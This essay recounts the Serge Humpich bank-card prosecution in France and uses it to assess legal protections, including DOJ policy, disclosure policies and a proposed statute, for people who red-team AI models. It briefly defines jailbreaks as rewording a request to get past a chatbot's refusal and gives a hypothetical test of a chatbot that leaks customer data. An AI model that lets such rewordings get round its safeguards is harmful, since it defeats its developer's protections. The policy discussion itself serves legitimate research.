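# The Serge Humpich prosecution and legal protection for people who test AI models for flaws

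## Why testing someone else's system can be an offence

People who look for faults in computer systems often test systems that other people own, such as payment cards, hospital databases and commercial chatbots. Many users depend on these systems but cannot inspect them. An outsider who finds a weakness can help both the owner and the users, but finding it, or proving that it is real, may break a criminal law or a contract. Security researchers have faced this problem for decades, and people who test AI models now face it too.

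In an early example, a Paris court convicted the French engineer Serge Humpich in 2000 after he demonstrated a flaw in French payment cards and offered to sell what he knew to GIE Cartes Bancaires, the banks' joint card body. How strongly his case supports legal protection for outsiders who test AI models depends on which of his acts the law punished and how the law has changed since.

### The terms

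| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | A condition or behaviour that lets a system break a safety, security or usage rule it is meant to keep. A flaw in security is a vulnerability. | A hotel lock opens for a key card that expired last week. |
| Demonstration | An act that proves a flaw is real by using it, as opposed to describing it. | A guest opens the door with the expired card while the manager watches. |
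| Good-faith research | Testing done to find or fix flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety or security. | An engineer tests only the lock on her own room and tells the manufacturer what she found. |
| Red teaming | Testing a system by acting as an adversary would. | A university group tries to make a public chatbot give dangerous advice. |
| Jailbreak | An input that gets a model to produce what its developer's rules forbid. | A chatbot refuses a request, then answers when the user words it differently. |
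| Coordinated disclosure | Reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing only after an agreed time. | The engineer writes to the lock maker in March and publishes in June. |
| Bug bounty | A standing offer to pay for reports of flaws. | A software company lists on its website what it pays for each kind of report. |

Testers often get into legal trouble for demonstrating a flaw. But an owner can dismiss a description as theory, and the people who have to fix the flaw want to see it happen. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and the items they looked for on the forms included evidence of the flaw and instructions for reproducing it. With an AI model, it is nearly impossible to separate describing a flaw from demonstrating it, because a tester cannot know that a jailbreak works without submitting it,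 which is already a demonstration.

Good faith is harder to define, because it concerns the tester's purpose as well as the tester's conduct. The US Department of Justice gives a widely used definition in *9-48.000*, a 2022 section of its manual for federal prosecutors. Good-faith researchers access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a manner designed to avoid harm, and use what they learn primarily to promote security or safety. The same passage excludes people who look for security holes in order to extort the owners. It does not otherwise mention money, so collecting a bounty does not in itself disqualify a researcher. But the owner offers a bounty in advance and sets its terms. A finder who names a price for a discovery nobody asked for is probably closer to extortion, and much depends on what the finder threatens to do if the owner refuses.

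*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) extends the definition beyond security to include attempts to bring out any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids. It also describes a shift in the meaning of red teaming. A red team in computer security is a group that has an organisation's permission to imitate an attacker, but in AI the term has come to include outsiders who test released models with or without the company's explicit consent. Much of the legal difficulty comes from the lack of permission.

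### Three sources of risk

The best-known criminal risk is unauthorised access, the offence of entering or staying in a computer system without the right to do so. French law calls it fraudulent access. A tester can therefore commit it without copying or damaging anything. In the United States, the main statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed as a narrow law in 1984 and later expanded with new prohibitions. According to *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020), studying or testing the security of any operational system could breach the CFAA, and machine learning research probably could too.

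This offence is hard to apply to AI models. A person who types a jailbreak into a chatbot usually has an account and the right to use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), which reports the views of an expert workshop, notes that many attacks on AI may involve no unauthorised access. But the CFAA also forbids damaging a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage broadly to include corrupting data or software and making a system less available. It is unclear whether getting a model to give a forbidden answer counts as damage under that definition.

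A tester who avoids unauthorised access can still commit a different offence by using something false. Forgery laws deal with counterfeit objects and documents, and fraud laws with deceit; neither depends on entry into a computer. The nearest modern match to Humpich's forged cards is the difficulty described in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler, 2025). The researchers planned a study of commercial age-verification systems in which participants would wear simple disguises and show the systems various identity cards. They worked with a legal clinic and took care to avoid unauthorised access, but found that anti-fraud laws, rather than the CFAA, were the obstacle, partly because the study used government-issued identity documents. Xiao and colleagues found similar elements of deception in penetration testing, web scraping and audits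 of AI systems, and they dispute the popular belief that software researchers now face only civil liability.

In France, a victim can start a criminal case by complaining to the police or the public prosecutor. If the prosecutor drops the complaint or does nothing for three months, the victim can take it to an investigating judge as a civil party (a victim who joins the case and may claim damages), according to the European e-Justice Portal's *Reporting a crime and my rights during the investigation or trial*. The prosecutor must prove guilt, and the prosecution may continue even if the victim withdraws the complaint, according to *Déposer plainte*, a leaflet from the consumer association CLCV.

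Civil law lets the owner act without a prosecutor. Anyone who opens an account with a model provider, the company that develops a model and runs it for users, accepts its terms of service, and violating the usage policy breaches those terms. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues examined the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others, and found that rules aimed at malicious users also prohibited much published safety research, including work on jailbreaks.

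Copyright law is a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, and a company can sue over a breach. A wilful breach for commercial advantage or private financial gain can also be a crime, so a tester who hopes to be paid may face prosecution as well as a lawsuit. The CFAA also allows both private lawsuits and prosecutions.

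An AI provider can close a researcher's account without going to court. The prominent AI models are available only to people with accounts, so their providers have more control over who studies them than search engine companies have. As of March 2024, Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, whose tests had found that its image generator reproduced other people's work. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account. For someone whose research depends on an account, losing it may be a stronger deterrent than the unlikely prospect of a lawsuit.

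### Whom each protection binds

An owner can promise not to sue people who test its systems within set rules. The promise usually appears in a vulnerability disclosure policy, a page that says what outsiders may test and how they should report flaws. The policy can also give permission to test, which matters in criminal law because access with the owner's permission is not unauthorised. But it binds only that owner. Another company whose system the test touches can still sue, and a prosecutor can still bring charges that do not depend on permission. Longpre and colleagues, who want AI companies to promise researchers protection from both lawsuits and closed accounts, accept that a company's promise covers civil but not criminal liability. Their model wording includes a pledge to make the researcher's good faith known if someone else takes legal action, since a company can hardly do more about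 another's claim.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reports. Jailbreaks were among the problems that companies most often declared out of scope in policies that mentioned AI.

In May 2022, the Department of Justice directed for the first time that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy binds the department's own lawyers, but it creates no right that a defendant could enforce in court. It also has no effect on private lawsuits under the CFAA, and Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* gives this limit as a reason for researchers not to rely on it. The department can also change or withdraw the policy without a vote in Congress.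 The 2022 text replaced a policy from 2014, and under the Department of Justice's *1-1.000*, the introduction to the prosecutors' manual, the Attorney General or the Deputy Attorney General may direct changes.

If a statute provides that research meeting certain conditions is not an offence, a judge has to apply it even when the owner objects and the prosecutor wants a conviction, and it stays in force until the legislature changes it. The DMCA has such exceptions for reverse engineering, encryption research and security testing. The main weakness of statutes is that each protects only what its wording covers. The DMCA's exceptions to the copyright rule on bypassing protections, for example, are not a defence to a charge of fraud or a claim for breach of contract. A statute also protects testers only in the country that passed it, while a tester and a model provider are often in different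 countries.

Longpre and colleagues think that a guarantee against criminal charges may need a statute. But in July 2022, participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought it was too soon to call for comprehensive legislation on liability for AI vulnerabilities, because nobody yet understood the existing law well enough to know whether it needed major changes.

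### One test under each protection

In a hypothetical case, Nadia, a software engineer in the United States, is a customer of an online pharmacy whose chatbot runs on a separate provider's model. She suspects that the chatbot will show one customer's records to another. To avoid seeing anyone's real records, she opens a second pharmacy account under an invented name and fills it with made-up notes about allergies. She then uses her own account to ask the chatbot for those notes, and it shows them to her. To check whether the fault lies in the model, she repeats the test with dummy records through a paid account at the model provider, and finds that it does. She reports the flaw to both companies and publishes nothing.

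If Nadia has no legal protection, the pharmacy could complain to the authorities that she reached data her account wasn't allowed to access, and a prosecutor might look into her use of a false name. Both companies could also sue her for breaking their terms and block her access.

Suppose the pharmacy has a disclosure policy that permits this kind of test and promises not to sue. That policy removes most of the basis for the pharmacy's own claim against Nadia and for a charge of unauthorised access to its system, since the pharmacy allowed the access. But the model provider has made no such promise. Its usage policy forbids attempts to get round the model's safeguards, and the provider closes her account the next morning.

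Suppose instead that neither company has promised anything, and Nadia can rely only on the Justice Department's policy. A federal prosecutor should decline to charge her under the CFAA, because she used her own dummy records, harmed nobody and reported what she found. The pharmacy can still sue. The policy does not cover the fraud laws, so the invented name could still be a problem, and if a new Attorney General rewrote the policy before her case came up, she could not ask a judge to hold the department to the old version. She would have even less protection if she had been testing for biased medical advice instead of leaked records. HackerOne (2025), which runs bug bounties, has complained that the policy does not explicitly cover AI testing for harms outside security. And if Nadia had threatened to publish unless the pharmacy paid her, a prosecutor would have good reason to see extortion.

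A hypothetical statute could protect Nadia by providing that anyone who tests in good faith and reports promptly neither commits unauthorised access nor owes damages for the test. If she met those conditions, a judge would have to dismiss the pharmacy's lawsuit and the access charge, even if the pharmacy and the prosecutor objected. Her account with the model provider would stay closed unless the statute also dealt with accounts, and she could still be charged over the false name unless it also covered fraud.

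## What Humpich found, offered and demonstrated

In the mid-1990s Serge Humpich was an engineer in his early thirties who wrote software for financial traders. He lived alone in a farmhouse outside Paris, where he spent his free time studying French bank cards. He bought a used payment terminal from a shopkeeper and spent four years taking it apart and doing calculations, according to The Irish Times' *Hacker reveals blind spot in bank system*, a report on his trial in January 2000. He said he had only wanted to prove to himself that he could defeat the system.

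### A key that had become too short

French banks had been putting chips on their cards since the late 1980s. For a small purchase, a shop's terminal checked whether a card was genuine without contacting the bank. It verified a value on the card that the banks had computed with a secret key. The method, called RSA, uses a number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds them can work out the secret key. The number therefore has to be too large for any available computer to factor in a useful time. The card group's number had 96 digits, or about 320 bits.

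According to The Register's *France braces for smart card fraud onslaught* (March 2000), Humpich factored it in about 1997. He could then make false cards that terminals accepted no matter which four-digit code the user typed. The Register noted that a false card would work only for smaller purchases that needed no online or telephone authorisation. Humpich had broken one of the checks by which card and terminal recognised each other. Yves Randoux, the card group's administrator, later stressed in Banque magazine (2001) that nobody in France had ever attacked the chip itself.

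Some specialists had suggested as early as 1983 that 96 digits were not enough, and Jean-Louis Desvignes, who headed the state's information-security service at the time of the affair, said that his service had warned the banks for 14 years. In July 1999 the Banque de France, the central bank, complained of "obsolescent technology", according to The Irish Times' *French banks panic at vulnerability of `smart cards' to electronic fraud*. A month later an international team broke a 512-bit RSA key, and by March 2000 a researcher at INRIA, the French computer science institute, had estimated that factoring a 320-bit number would take a few days of computer time. The French cryptographer Jacques Stern considered Humpich's feat modest.

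The mathematical weakness was probably already known. But earlier warnings had been about what somebody might do one day, and Humpich had a card that worked in a real machine. The card group did not need him to tell it that its key was short, so all he had to sell was proof that the weakness was usable and what he had learned about the terminals while building that proof.

### The offer and the metro tickets

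Humpich approached the card group through a lawyer in 1998. According to RTFlash's summary of a March 2000 French press article, he first made contact in the spring and wanted to negotiate over his technical know-how and help the group close the gaps. He also left a description of his invention in a sealed envelope at the patent office, which inventors in France do to prove the date of their work.

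Humpich was open about wanting a commercial deal. *prove me wrong, go to jail* (Gerck, 2000), a post to a cryptography mailing list, quoted him from a news report: "You can steal everything or you can do something commercial." Gerck conceded that one might question Humpich's right to charge for advice nobody had requested, but asked why he should give it away.

The card group entered into talks. At some point Humpich used his homemade cards to buy books of metro tickets from vending machines in Paris. He kept the receipts to prove that the group had no record of the purchase, according to Information Security magazine's *Security Wire Digest, Vol. 2, No. 4* (2000). According to The Irish Times' account of the trial, the group then objected that ticket machines had low security and asked him to turn four blank cards into working ones, which he did in half an hour. The group was only pretending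 to negotiate, according to the same account, and had filed a complaint without telling him.

Three parts of the story are in dispute: how much he asked for, how many ticket books he bought, and whether the card group had asked him to buy them. The figure of 200 million francs comes from Cybercrime Magazine's *Ethical Hacking Gone Wrong In 1999* (2026), which retells an old Wall Street Journal article.

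| Account | Price asked | Ticket books | Reason for the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Irish Times, January 2000 | £240,000 | Two | The card group requested it |
| Information Security magazine, January 2000 | Some 10 million francs | No number given | Humpich said the group had wanted it; the group said he obtained the tickets illegally |
| RTFlash, March 2000 | No figure given | Eleven | The group distrusted his claims |
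| Cybercrime Magazine, 2026 | 200 million francs | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The pounds are Irish pounds. The Irish Times gives the fine that the prosecutor recommended at the trial as £6,000, and Information Security magazine gives it as 50,000 francs, so a pound was worth a little over eight francs. Humpich's £240,000 was therefore about 2 million francs, a hundredth of the highest figure. Cybercrime Magazine is a weak source for that figure, since it reports at second hand and dates the verdict to February 1999, a year too early. The factor of a hundred may also come from a confusion of units, because France replaced a hundred old francs with one new franc in 1960 and many people went on quoting large sums in old francs for decades. That is only a guess, and it does not explain the figure of 10 million.

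The Irish Times put the annual turnover of the French card business at £400 million, or roughly 3.3 billion francs. Two million francs would have been 0.06% of that, a plausible fee for a specialist's work. Two hundred million would have been 6%, which is hard to explain as a consultant's fee and easier to see as a payment to avoid a disaster.

The card group called the offer blackmail, while Humpich called it a sale of consulting services. Neither The Irish Times nor Information Security magazine reports that he threatened to publish the key or use the cards if the group refused. The group could reply that the threat was implied, since he held a working false card and named a price. Still, Humpich gave his name, used a lawyer and kept the receipts from his purchases, which would be unusual for a blackmailer.

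The number of ticket books matters less, though it bears on how restrained Humpich was. Two books cost £13.20, about 110 francs, so eleven would have cost about 600 francs. Neither sum is large enough to suggest that he wanted free travel. The encyclopedia article *Serge Humpich*, which relies here on the French hacker publication Pirates Magazine, reports that he bought eleven books with ten cards at two stations. One purchase would have shown that the flaw was real. Ten cards showed, perhaps to people who had refused to believe him, that he could repeat the purchase at will, but a tester trying to do as little as possible would have stopped sooner.

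The most important of the three disputes is whether the card group asked Humpich to buy the tickets, because a request would make it hard for the group to complain afterwards. The Irish Times reported in January and March 2000 that it did, though both articles are sympathetic to Humpich. RTFlash reports only that the people he was dealing with were distrustful and that he went out and bought tickets. Both accounts could be partly true. If the negotiators demanded proof without saying what kind, they did not ask Humpich to use false cards in a metro station, but he could reasonably have thought they did. The later test on four blank cards, if it took place, favours Humpich, because the group would have asked him to make more false cards after it knew about the first ones.

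Even a written request from the card group would not have covered the ticket machines. They belonged to the Paris metro, and the card group could not give permission on the metro's behalf.

### Arrest, dismissal and trial

After the complaint, the police began to intercept Humpich's communications. In September 1998, 30 officers raided the farmhouse and detained him.

By his account, Desvignes, a senior official whose service dealt with the security of such systems, had hoped to hire Humpich, but the police chief preferred to arrest him. Desvignes did not have the final say, and the banks had already filed a complaint.

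The public heard nothing about the affair for most of a year. The weekly L'Express reported it at the start of July 1999, according to *Les cartes bleues à puce sont piratables* (1999), an item on a French community news site. The Irish Times reported that at least two television reports never aired, one of them after the card group threatened to sue the station for "incitement to fraud". Humpich's internet provider wanted to close his website because the provider had also been threatened with legal action.

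His employer dismissed him in August 1999, when the authorities charged him. That was almost a year after the arrest but only weeks after the first press reports, and Humpich said the company had become nervous about employing a hacker who was in the news. The publicity probably led to his dismissal more directly than the ticket purchase did. In March 2000 The Irish Times still described him as unemployed, while The Register reported that he was working as a consultant to Sony on security devices for digital video.

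Humpich was tried in Paris on 21 January 2000. The prosecutor recommended a two-year suspended sentence and the 50,000-franc fine. On 25 February the court convicted him and gave him a ten-month suspended prison sentence. Humpich told reporters that day that it was only a matter of time before someone repeated his discovery.

### The key becomes public

Eight days later, on 4 March, someone anonymously posted the 96-digit key on a French online cryptology forum. The Irish Times traced the message to a cyber café on the boulevard Saint-Michel in Paris. The timing made Humpich an obvious suspect, and an anonymous contributor to a French community news site joked about revenge. Humpich told The Register that he had not posted it. This may well be true, because by then many people could have done the factoring. The poster's identity remains unknown.

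The date of the key's publication is also in doubt. *Multiple vulnerabilities exist within credit card chips* (2002), a technical note by the CERT Coordination Center, gives 9 February 2000, before the verdict, but the contemporary evidence is better for March. The deputy André Santini gave 4 March in a written question to the government, *Question écrite n° 44003*. According to *Cartes Bleues, un aveu* (2000), the card group acknowledged on Friday 10 March that one of its keys had appeared online the previous weekend. If the February date were right, the suspicion that the key was published in revenge for the verdict would have no basis.

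The card group's spokesman admitted that a forger could use the key to make a false card for payment machines. He insisted that the banks, not their customers, would bear any loss. Experts disputed this, because a forger might be able to charge purchases to real accounts. Desvignes said publicly that the banks had to act on a large scale, which could mean replacing millions of card readers.

Within three weeks of Humpich's conviction, Roland Moreno, the inventor of the French smart card and a leading figure in the industry, tried to restore confidence by publicly offering a million francs to anyone who could extract the code from three cards and a reader. The prize was half of what Humpich had asked for, if the lowest figure is right. Moreno drafted the conditions carefully and had to concede that the 320-bit key was breakable. His offer shows how much depends on whether the industry or the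 researcher makes the first approach.

### How the banks repaired the system

In November 1999, the card group began issuing cards with a key more than twice as long as the old one. This was over a year after Humpich's arrest and four months before the old key became public. The card group expected to finish the changeover in 2004, but consumer groups wanted it to replace every old card and terminal at once.

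Randoux gave the group's side in September 2001. He wrote that it had detected no fraud based on Humpich's discovery. It already had a plan to upgrade security between 1998 and 2004, and the media impact of the affair had led it to bring some of the measures forward. By then practically all cards in circulation had the longer keys. The other repairs were these:

- Cards with a new generation of chip, which protected the secret code better, were due from autumn 2001.
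- Every shop terminal was to have software that could handle the long keys by the end of 2001, and to meet EMV, the international standard for chip cards, by 30 April 2003.
- Cash machines in France would read the chip for every withdrawal, leaving the magnetic strip for use abroad.
- The banks would update their servers to handle the richer information that terminals now sent them.

Randoux credits the press coverage, not Humpich's private approach in 1998, with the change of timetable. The group had helped to convict Humpich and had good reason to play down his influence, so Randoux's silence about that approach proves little. But his account fits the dates. Humpich had shown working cards to the group by September 1998, and the new cards appeared only after L'Express had made the matter public.

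Two other sources bear on his claim that there was no fraud. The deputy Jean-Pierre Brard led a parliamentary inquiry that began in May 2000, soon after the affair had raised public doubts about bank cards. His report, *Rapport d'information sur la sécurité des cartes bancaires* (2001), treated fraud with this kind of false card as possible but not yet seen in practice. In September 2002, however, the CERT Coordination Center, an American centre that collects and publishes reports of security flaws, wrote that criminals had begun to forge such cards and that most terminals either lacked the new check or still accepted the older cards. Both statements can be true, since criminals may have started in the year between them. The CERT note gives no cases or amounts, so the size of the fraud is unknown. It suggests that Randoux's timetable for the terminals had slipped, or that the upgrade left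 the old weakness open so that customers could keep using old cards.

Estimates of the cost vary widely. Desvignes put replacement at 500 million francs and the cost of lost public trust at 30 billion. The immediate replacement that consumer groups demanded would have cost more than £1.2 billion (about 10 billion francs). The Register repeated an estimate of up to $5 billion (over 30 billion francs) for a new generation of cards and readers. Randoux put the combined investment by banks and shops at several billion francs. These figures cover different amounts of equipment over different periods, so they cannot be ranked by accuracy.

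Desvignes's figure for lost trust is the most doubtful. Randoux cited a survey by the polling company Sofres in which more than 98% of cardholders said they were satisfied with their card. The card group had commissioned the survey and had an interest in the result, and people can be satisfied with a card and still doubt its security. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a loss of trust worth 60 times the cost of replacement.

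Humpich's lowest price was small compared with any of these sums. But paying him would not have saved the banks the cost of the repair, because the key was too short and they would have had to replace it even if he kept quiet. They could have bought advice on the work and perhaps some time.

### One recipient, who was also the complainant

Humpich reported the flaw only to the card group. The group then decided whether to believe him, how quickly to fix the flaw, whether to warn anyone else, and whether to treat his offer as a sale or a crime. It had a commercial interest in each decision. The Irish Times reported that the group had not wanted to alarm French businesses, which were already complaining about the cost of the euro and the millennium bug.

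Humpich's findings also mattered to people outside the card group. By 2001 about 623,000 French merchants and service providers accepted bank cards, and they had to buy terminals that the group approved. Tens of millions of cardholders depended on its assurances. The Banque de France and Desvignes's service both thought the technology was too weak. Humpich did not give his report to any of them, and the group had no reason to pass it on. His choice to approach only the group was understandable, since no one else could change the cards or was likely to pay him. But it left him without an outside witness who could have said whether the group had asked for the metro tickets.

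Brard's report describes a bill, then before Parliament, that aimed to spread this responsibility by creating an observatory for payment-card security. Its members would include card issuers, merchants, consumers, government departments and members of Parliament, and the Banque de France would provide the secretariat. Brard contrasted it with the card group's board, on which the eleven main French financial institutions sat. The bill would also free cardholders from liability when someone used a counterfeit of their card while they still had the real one. The card group attacked an earlier version of the cardholder rules as "inappropriate, even serious". The observatory would let outsiders see the system's weaknesses, but Brard did not describe it as a place where someone like Humpich could bring a discovery.

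Laurent Pele reported the weakness to the CERT Coordination Center, which notified the card group on 22 April 2002. The card group was therefore no longer the only organisation that could decide what to do with a report. It sent no statement, and on 18 September the centre published its note anyway. The centre advised merchants to upgrade their terminals and holders of old cards to get new ones, and it thanked Pele by name. The key had been public for two years by then, so Pele's report was far less sensitive than Humpich's.

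## What the Paris courts convicted him of

On 25 February 2000, the thirteenth criminal chamber of the Paris court convicted Humpich under two laws. The first, of 30 December 1991, punishes forging payment cards. The second, of 5 January 1988, is known as the Godfrain law and deals with computer fraud. Its offences are now in articles 323-1 to 323-3 of the Penal Code.

The card group had called Humpich's offer blackmail, but neither The Irish Times' account of the charges nor the list of offences in a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French Parliament, includes blackmail or theft. Some critics of the sentence still concentrated on the metro tickets. *Humpich, peine confirmée* (2000), a post on a French community news site, doubted that "stealing" a book of tickets deserved ten months. It also asked whether the courts blamed Humpich for negotiating in private or for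 finding the flaw at all. They did not convict him of negotiating, but he had found the flaw by taking a payment terminal apart, which the court treated as fraudulent access.

### The offences and the facts

| Offence | What the law forbids | What Humpich did |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfeiting a payment card (1991 law) | Making a false card or falsifying a real one | Programmed blank chip cards so that terminals took them for bank cards |
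| Using a counterfeit card (1991 law) | Using a false card, or trying to, while knowing that it is false | Bought metro tickets from machines |
| Fraudulent access (article 323-1) | Entering all or part of a data system without the right to | Took apart a payment terminal, reached the data inside and decrypted it |
| Fraudulently remaining (article 323-1) | Staying in such a system without the right to | Went on searching the terminal to identify and decrypt its encryption algorithm |
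| Fraudulent introduction of data (article 323-3) | Putting data into such a system without the right to | Put new data on chip cards to deceive the terminal |

The two card offences were the easier ones to prove. Before 1991, no French offence specifically covered forging an electronic card. The general forgery offence covered only writing in visible signs, so a forger who altered only the magnetic strip committed no crime until he used the card, when prosecutors could charge him with fraud. The 1991 law made it an offence to make the card, and the courts first applied it in the Humpich case. Humpich had bought his cards blank from abroad and had manufactured nothing, but he had programmed them to pass for real bank cards, which counted as counterfeiting. He had bought the tickets to validate his discovery, but the offence of using a false card covers any knowing use, whatever the purpose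 or the amount.

The access offence concerned an earlier stage, when Humpich was still working alone. He had bought his terminal second-hand from a bankrupt restaurant owner, and no merchant was using it. The judges nevertheless held that he had entered someone else's system by opening it. They reasoned that a payment terminal is meant to receive payments from the card network and checks during each transaction that the card is genuine. That made it an integral part of the network's data system, even when it stood by itself in a private house, so owning it was no defence.

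The ruling has some merit. Merchants throughout the network owned terminals, and if ownership had given them the right to decrypt whatever was inside, the law would have left the system unprotected wherever a merchant had bought one. But the ruling is hard on researchers, who often buy their own device so they can study it without disturbing anyone. Humpich's work on the terminal interrupted no payment and exposed no customer's account. Under the court's reasoning, working on his own machine reduced the harm but did not make the access lawful. The ruling also leaves buyers unsure what they may do, since they can't tell from an ordinary second-hand sale that criminal law still treats part of the machine as belonging to a system run by someone else.

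The offence of introducing data covered much the same conduct as the card offences, but concerned what that conduct did to the system instead of the card. Humpich counterfeited cards by writing the data on his own cards, and he used them by presenting them to a terminal. The data could deceive the terminal only when the terminal read the cards.

Prosecutors might have added a copyright charge. The software that identifies bank cards is a protected work, and French law allows people to decompile software (turn the finished program back into readable instructions) only for limited purposes. Defeating a security function is not one of them. By 2005, the maximum penalty for infringing copyright in software was three years in prison and €300,000. This charge too would have concerned how Humpich studied the system, regardless of what he did with the results.

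### Intent and motive

French criminal law distinguishes intent from motive. For offences like these, intent means knowing what one is doing and that the law forbids it. Motive is the reason for doing it. A man who breaks into an office to show the owner that the alarm is faulty intends to break in, and his wish to help does not change that.

Humpich acted out of curiosity, a wish to warn the card group and the hope of being paid. He compared his curiosity to knowing about treasure that nobody else could find. "How could you sleep at night without doing it," he asked in an interview that The Irish Times quoted. The judges did not accept the supposedly scientific nature of his work as a defence.

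The courts' reasoning on the card offences is easy to defend. Humpich had programmed cards so that machines would accept them as real, and he must have known that this was forbidden. Once the courts had established that, it did not matter whether his wish to draw attention to the flaw was admirable, self-interested or both. The 1991 law would also be much harder to enforce if a good motive were a complete defence, because almost anyone caught with a forged card could claim to be doing research, and a court would have trouble disproving it.

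The argument that Humpich knew he was breaking the law is weaker for the access offence, which concerned his years of study, than for the afternoon he used forged cards at the ticket machines. Most people know that they may not pay with a forged card, but far fewer would guess that they may not read the contents of a machine they have bought. Before this case, Humpich also had little reason to think that an isolated terminal counted as part of the card group's system. His uncertainty was unlikely to prevent a conviction, because French courts generally hold people to the law whether or not they have studied it.

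A safe harbour based on the American definition of good-faith research would depend largely on the researcher's purpose. A court that treats purpose as irrelevant to guilt cannot apply such a definition unless the legislature writes one into the offence. Otherwise, a good purpose can help a researcher only before trial, by persuading the owner not to complain or the prosecutor not to charge, or at sentencing.

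### The sentence and the appeal

Humpich faced up to seven years in prison and a fine of 5 million francs, according to *Le Bug des Cartes Bleues* (1999), posted on the same community site two months before the trial. Those are the maximum penalties for card forgery alone. The data offences carried lower maximums. Even after Parliament raised them in 2004, they were two years in prison for simple access and five for introducing data.

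The prosecutor asked for a two-year suspended sentence and a fine of 50,000 francs, much less than the maximum. The court imposed a ten-month suspended sentence, so Humpich would not go to prison unless he offended again. He also had to pay the card group one franc in damages and the full costs of the case, which were substantial. No fine appears in accounts of the final sentence, so the courts probably did not impose one.

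The single franc is weak evidence of how much harm the judges thought he had done. French claimants who want a favourable finding more than money often ask for a symbolic franc, and the card group may well have asked for no more. The ten-month sentence is more informative. It was about an eighth of the maximum and less than half of what the prosecutor wanted. Humpich's motive probably influenced the sentence, though the trivial value of the tickets could also explain the leniency.

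Humpich appealed, and so did the prosecutor's office, which wanted a heavier sentence. The Register reported in March 2000 that Humpich's appeal was pending, but he withdrew it before the hearing. On 6 December 2000, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the conviction and left the sentence at ten months suspended. It also adopted the trial court's view that an isolated terminal is part of the payment system. Press and forum reports accurately said that the court had "confirmed" the sentence, but they could give the impression that it had refused Humpich a lighter sentence, when it had in fact refused the prosecution a heavier one.

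### If Humpich had acted differently

The usual objections to Humpich are that he asked for money and used forged cards. The following table shows which offences would have remained, under the law and the courts' reasoning in 2000, if he had changed only one thing.

| Change | Access and remaining | Introducing data | Making cards | Using cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He asks for no money | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
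| He makes cards but buys nothing | Remains | Probably remains | Remains | Probably falls away |
| He makes no cards and only describes the flaw | Remains | Falls away | Falls away | Falls away |
| The card group invites him in writing before he opens the terminal | Falls away | Falls away, except perhaps at the metro | Probably falls away | Could remain at the metro |
| The group invites him in writing in 1998 | Remains | Remains for earlier tests | Remains for earlier cards | Could remain at the metro |
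| He reports to the state instead | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |

Humpich's request for money has badly damaged his reputation as a researcher, but payment is not an element of any of the five offences. If he had given his findings away, the card group might have been less angry and might not have complained, and the prosecutor or the judges might have been more lenient. If the case had still reached court, though, the verdict should have been the same.

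If Humpich had not bought the metro tickets, the case would have lost its clearest instance of using a false card. The counterfeiting charge would remain, because the offence was complete once he had programmed a card. The charge of introducing data would probably remain too, since he would presumably have tried the cards in his own terminal, which the court regarded as part of the payment system. A strict prosecutor might also have treated that test as use of a false card.

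Humpich could have avoided the card offences only by making no cards and sending the card group a written description of the flaw. The access offence would still have applied, because he had learned of the flaw by opening the terminal. A mathematician who obtained the group's number from another source and factored it on paper would probably have committed none of the offences.

Written permission from the card group would have made the largest difference, if it had come early enough. The court had treated the terminal as part of the group's system, so the group could presumably have authorized him to open it. A card made at the group's request for an agreed test would also be hard to call a counterfeit. But Humpich had spent years working on the terminal before he approached anyone, and permission given in 1998 could not have made that earlier work lawful.

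If the card group had asked him in writing to buy the tickets, the request might have given him a defence to the charge of using false cards, or at least made a conviction for it look unfair. It would not have covered what he had already done with the terminal or the cards he had already made. On the court's reasoning, the group could perhaps have consented to his putting false data into a ticket machine's payment terminal, since that too was part of its system, but not to the metro's sale of the tickets.

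Humpich would still have committed all the offences if he had done everything else the same but taken his findings to the government's information-security service or the Banque de France instead of the card group, because none of the offences depends on whom the finder tells. He might still have been better off, since officials who already thought the key was too short would have had less reason to demand a demonstration or suspect blackmail. That would have made a prosecution less likely, but it would not have given him a legal defence.

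### The law of 15 November 2001

Parliament changed the law less than a year after the appeal ruling. The affair had created demand for "yes-cards", forged cards that approve any code, and websites offered software, instructions and suppliers' addresses for making them. In March 2000 The Irish Times repeated French press reports that everything needed to make one could be bought online for about £300, or some 2,500 francs. Supplying these things was not in itself an offence under existing law.

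Card crime was also rising quickly. The police recorded 28,000 cases of card falsification in 1998 and 49,000 in 2000. *La réforme des cartes bancaires par la loi du 15 novembre 2001* (Leplat, 2001), a lawyer's commentary on the new law, cites the card group's estimate that fraud totalled 1.75 billion francs. The first cause it lists is that people could pay online with only a card number and an expiry date, and the second is the sale of forgery equipment and programs on the internet. Humpich's method cannot have contributed much, because Brard's report in July 2001 still found no use of yes-cards in practice. Parliament was therefore acting partly against a kind of fraud that it expected but had not yet seen.

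The new law made it an offence to make, acquire, hold, transfer, offer or make available equipment, programs or "any data" designed or specially adapted for forging cards. It also made attempts punishable, which the 1991 law had not done. A later ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale gives the maximum penalty as seven years in prison and a €750,000 fine, the same as for forging a card. Courts also had to confiscate the forged cards and the equipment and software used to make them.

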